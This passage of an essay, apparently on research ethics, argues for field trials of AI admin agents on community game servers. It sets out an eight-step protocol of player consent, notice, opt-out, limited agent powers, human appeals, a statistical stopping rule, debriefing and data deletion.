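Server owners can already install an AI admin without an ethics board, an appeal process or a count of its mistakes. If researchers stay away, players will still encounter these agents, and owners will have to judge them from a few pleasant conversations. *CivilServant* (2018) makes a similar argument about online platforms. They already monitor and intervene in people's lives, and field experiments could help them use that power wisely if the experiments can be reconciled with democratic values.

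The argument is strongest where the agent is already running, because researchers who add an appeal process and check its bans would probably leave players better off. It is weaker where researchers bring the agent themselves, because the low download counts for the existing plugins suggest that most of these servers would otherwise have no AI admin. Researchers therefore have an ethical reason, as well as a statistical one, to start with owners who already want an agent. Even where an owner hasn't told players about the agent, the argument doesn't entitle researchers to keep it secret.

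A trial also has to be designed well enough to produce useful evidence. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, doubted the scientific quality of the Reddit experiment and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". An eight-week trial on two servers would put players at risk while producing almost no evidence about the agent's effects.

### A protocol for a community server

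A trial could go through the following steps in order.

1. The researchers explain to the players what the agent can do and how similar agents have failed, and change the plan in response to objections. Interviews and design workshops, like those planned in the University of Melbourne's *Playing with the “Judge, Jury and Executioner*, would help here. An ethics board reviews the revised plan, and then the players vote on it in secret, so that nobody has to defy the owner in public.

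2. Everyone who joins later sees a short notice before they can chat. It names the agent as an AI, lists its powers and says where the data goes and how to reach a human. People should write this notice and answer questions about it, because an AI can get such things wrong, as Autcraft's did when a player asked how it worked.

3. Players can opt out at any time with a simple command and keep their place on the server. The software then removes their messages from the agent's input, protects their buildings from it and sends their disputes to human staff. The researchers report how many people opted out. If most of the newcomers do, the regulars' vote no longer says much about what the server wants.

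4. The agent starts with few powers. It might be able to answer questions, restore damage and impose one ten-minute ban per player per day, with ordinary code to enforce the limits. It gets new powers only if the board and the players approve them.

5. A person who took no part in the original decision hears appeals within a day. Banned players need a way to appeal from outside the server. If the person overturns a ban, the researchers correct the record everywhere it appears, including in chat if the agent announced the ban there.

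6. The researchers set a stopping rule before they begin. For example, a human reviews every ban, and the trial stops if four of the first twenty prove wrong. If the agent's true error rate were 5%, this rule would stop the trial by bad luck only about 2% of the time. If it were 30%, the rule would stop the trial about 89% of the time. One serious harm, such as revealing a child's address, stops it at once.

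7. The researchers debrief people as soon as the trial ends, including those who left or were banned. Each person can see what the agent did to them and withdraw their data before a stated date. Everyone gets the results in plain language and a chance to argue about them in public.

8. The researchers delete the raw chat on a date that they announced at the start, once the time for appeals and withdrawals has passed, and keep only counts that can't identify anyone. They also get written confirmation that the model provider has deleted its copies, because everything Wren typed about the forest will have passed through the provider's computers too.
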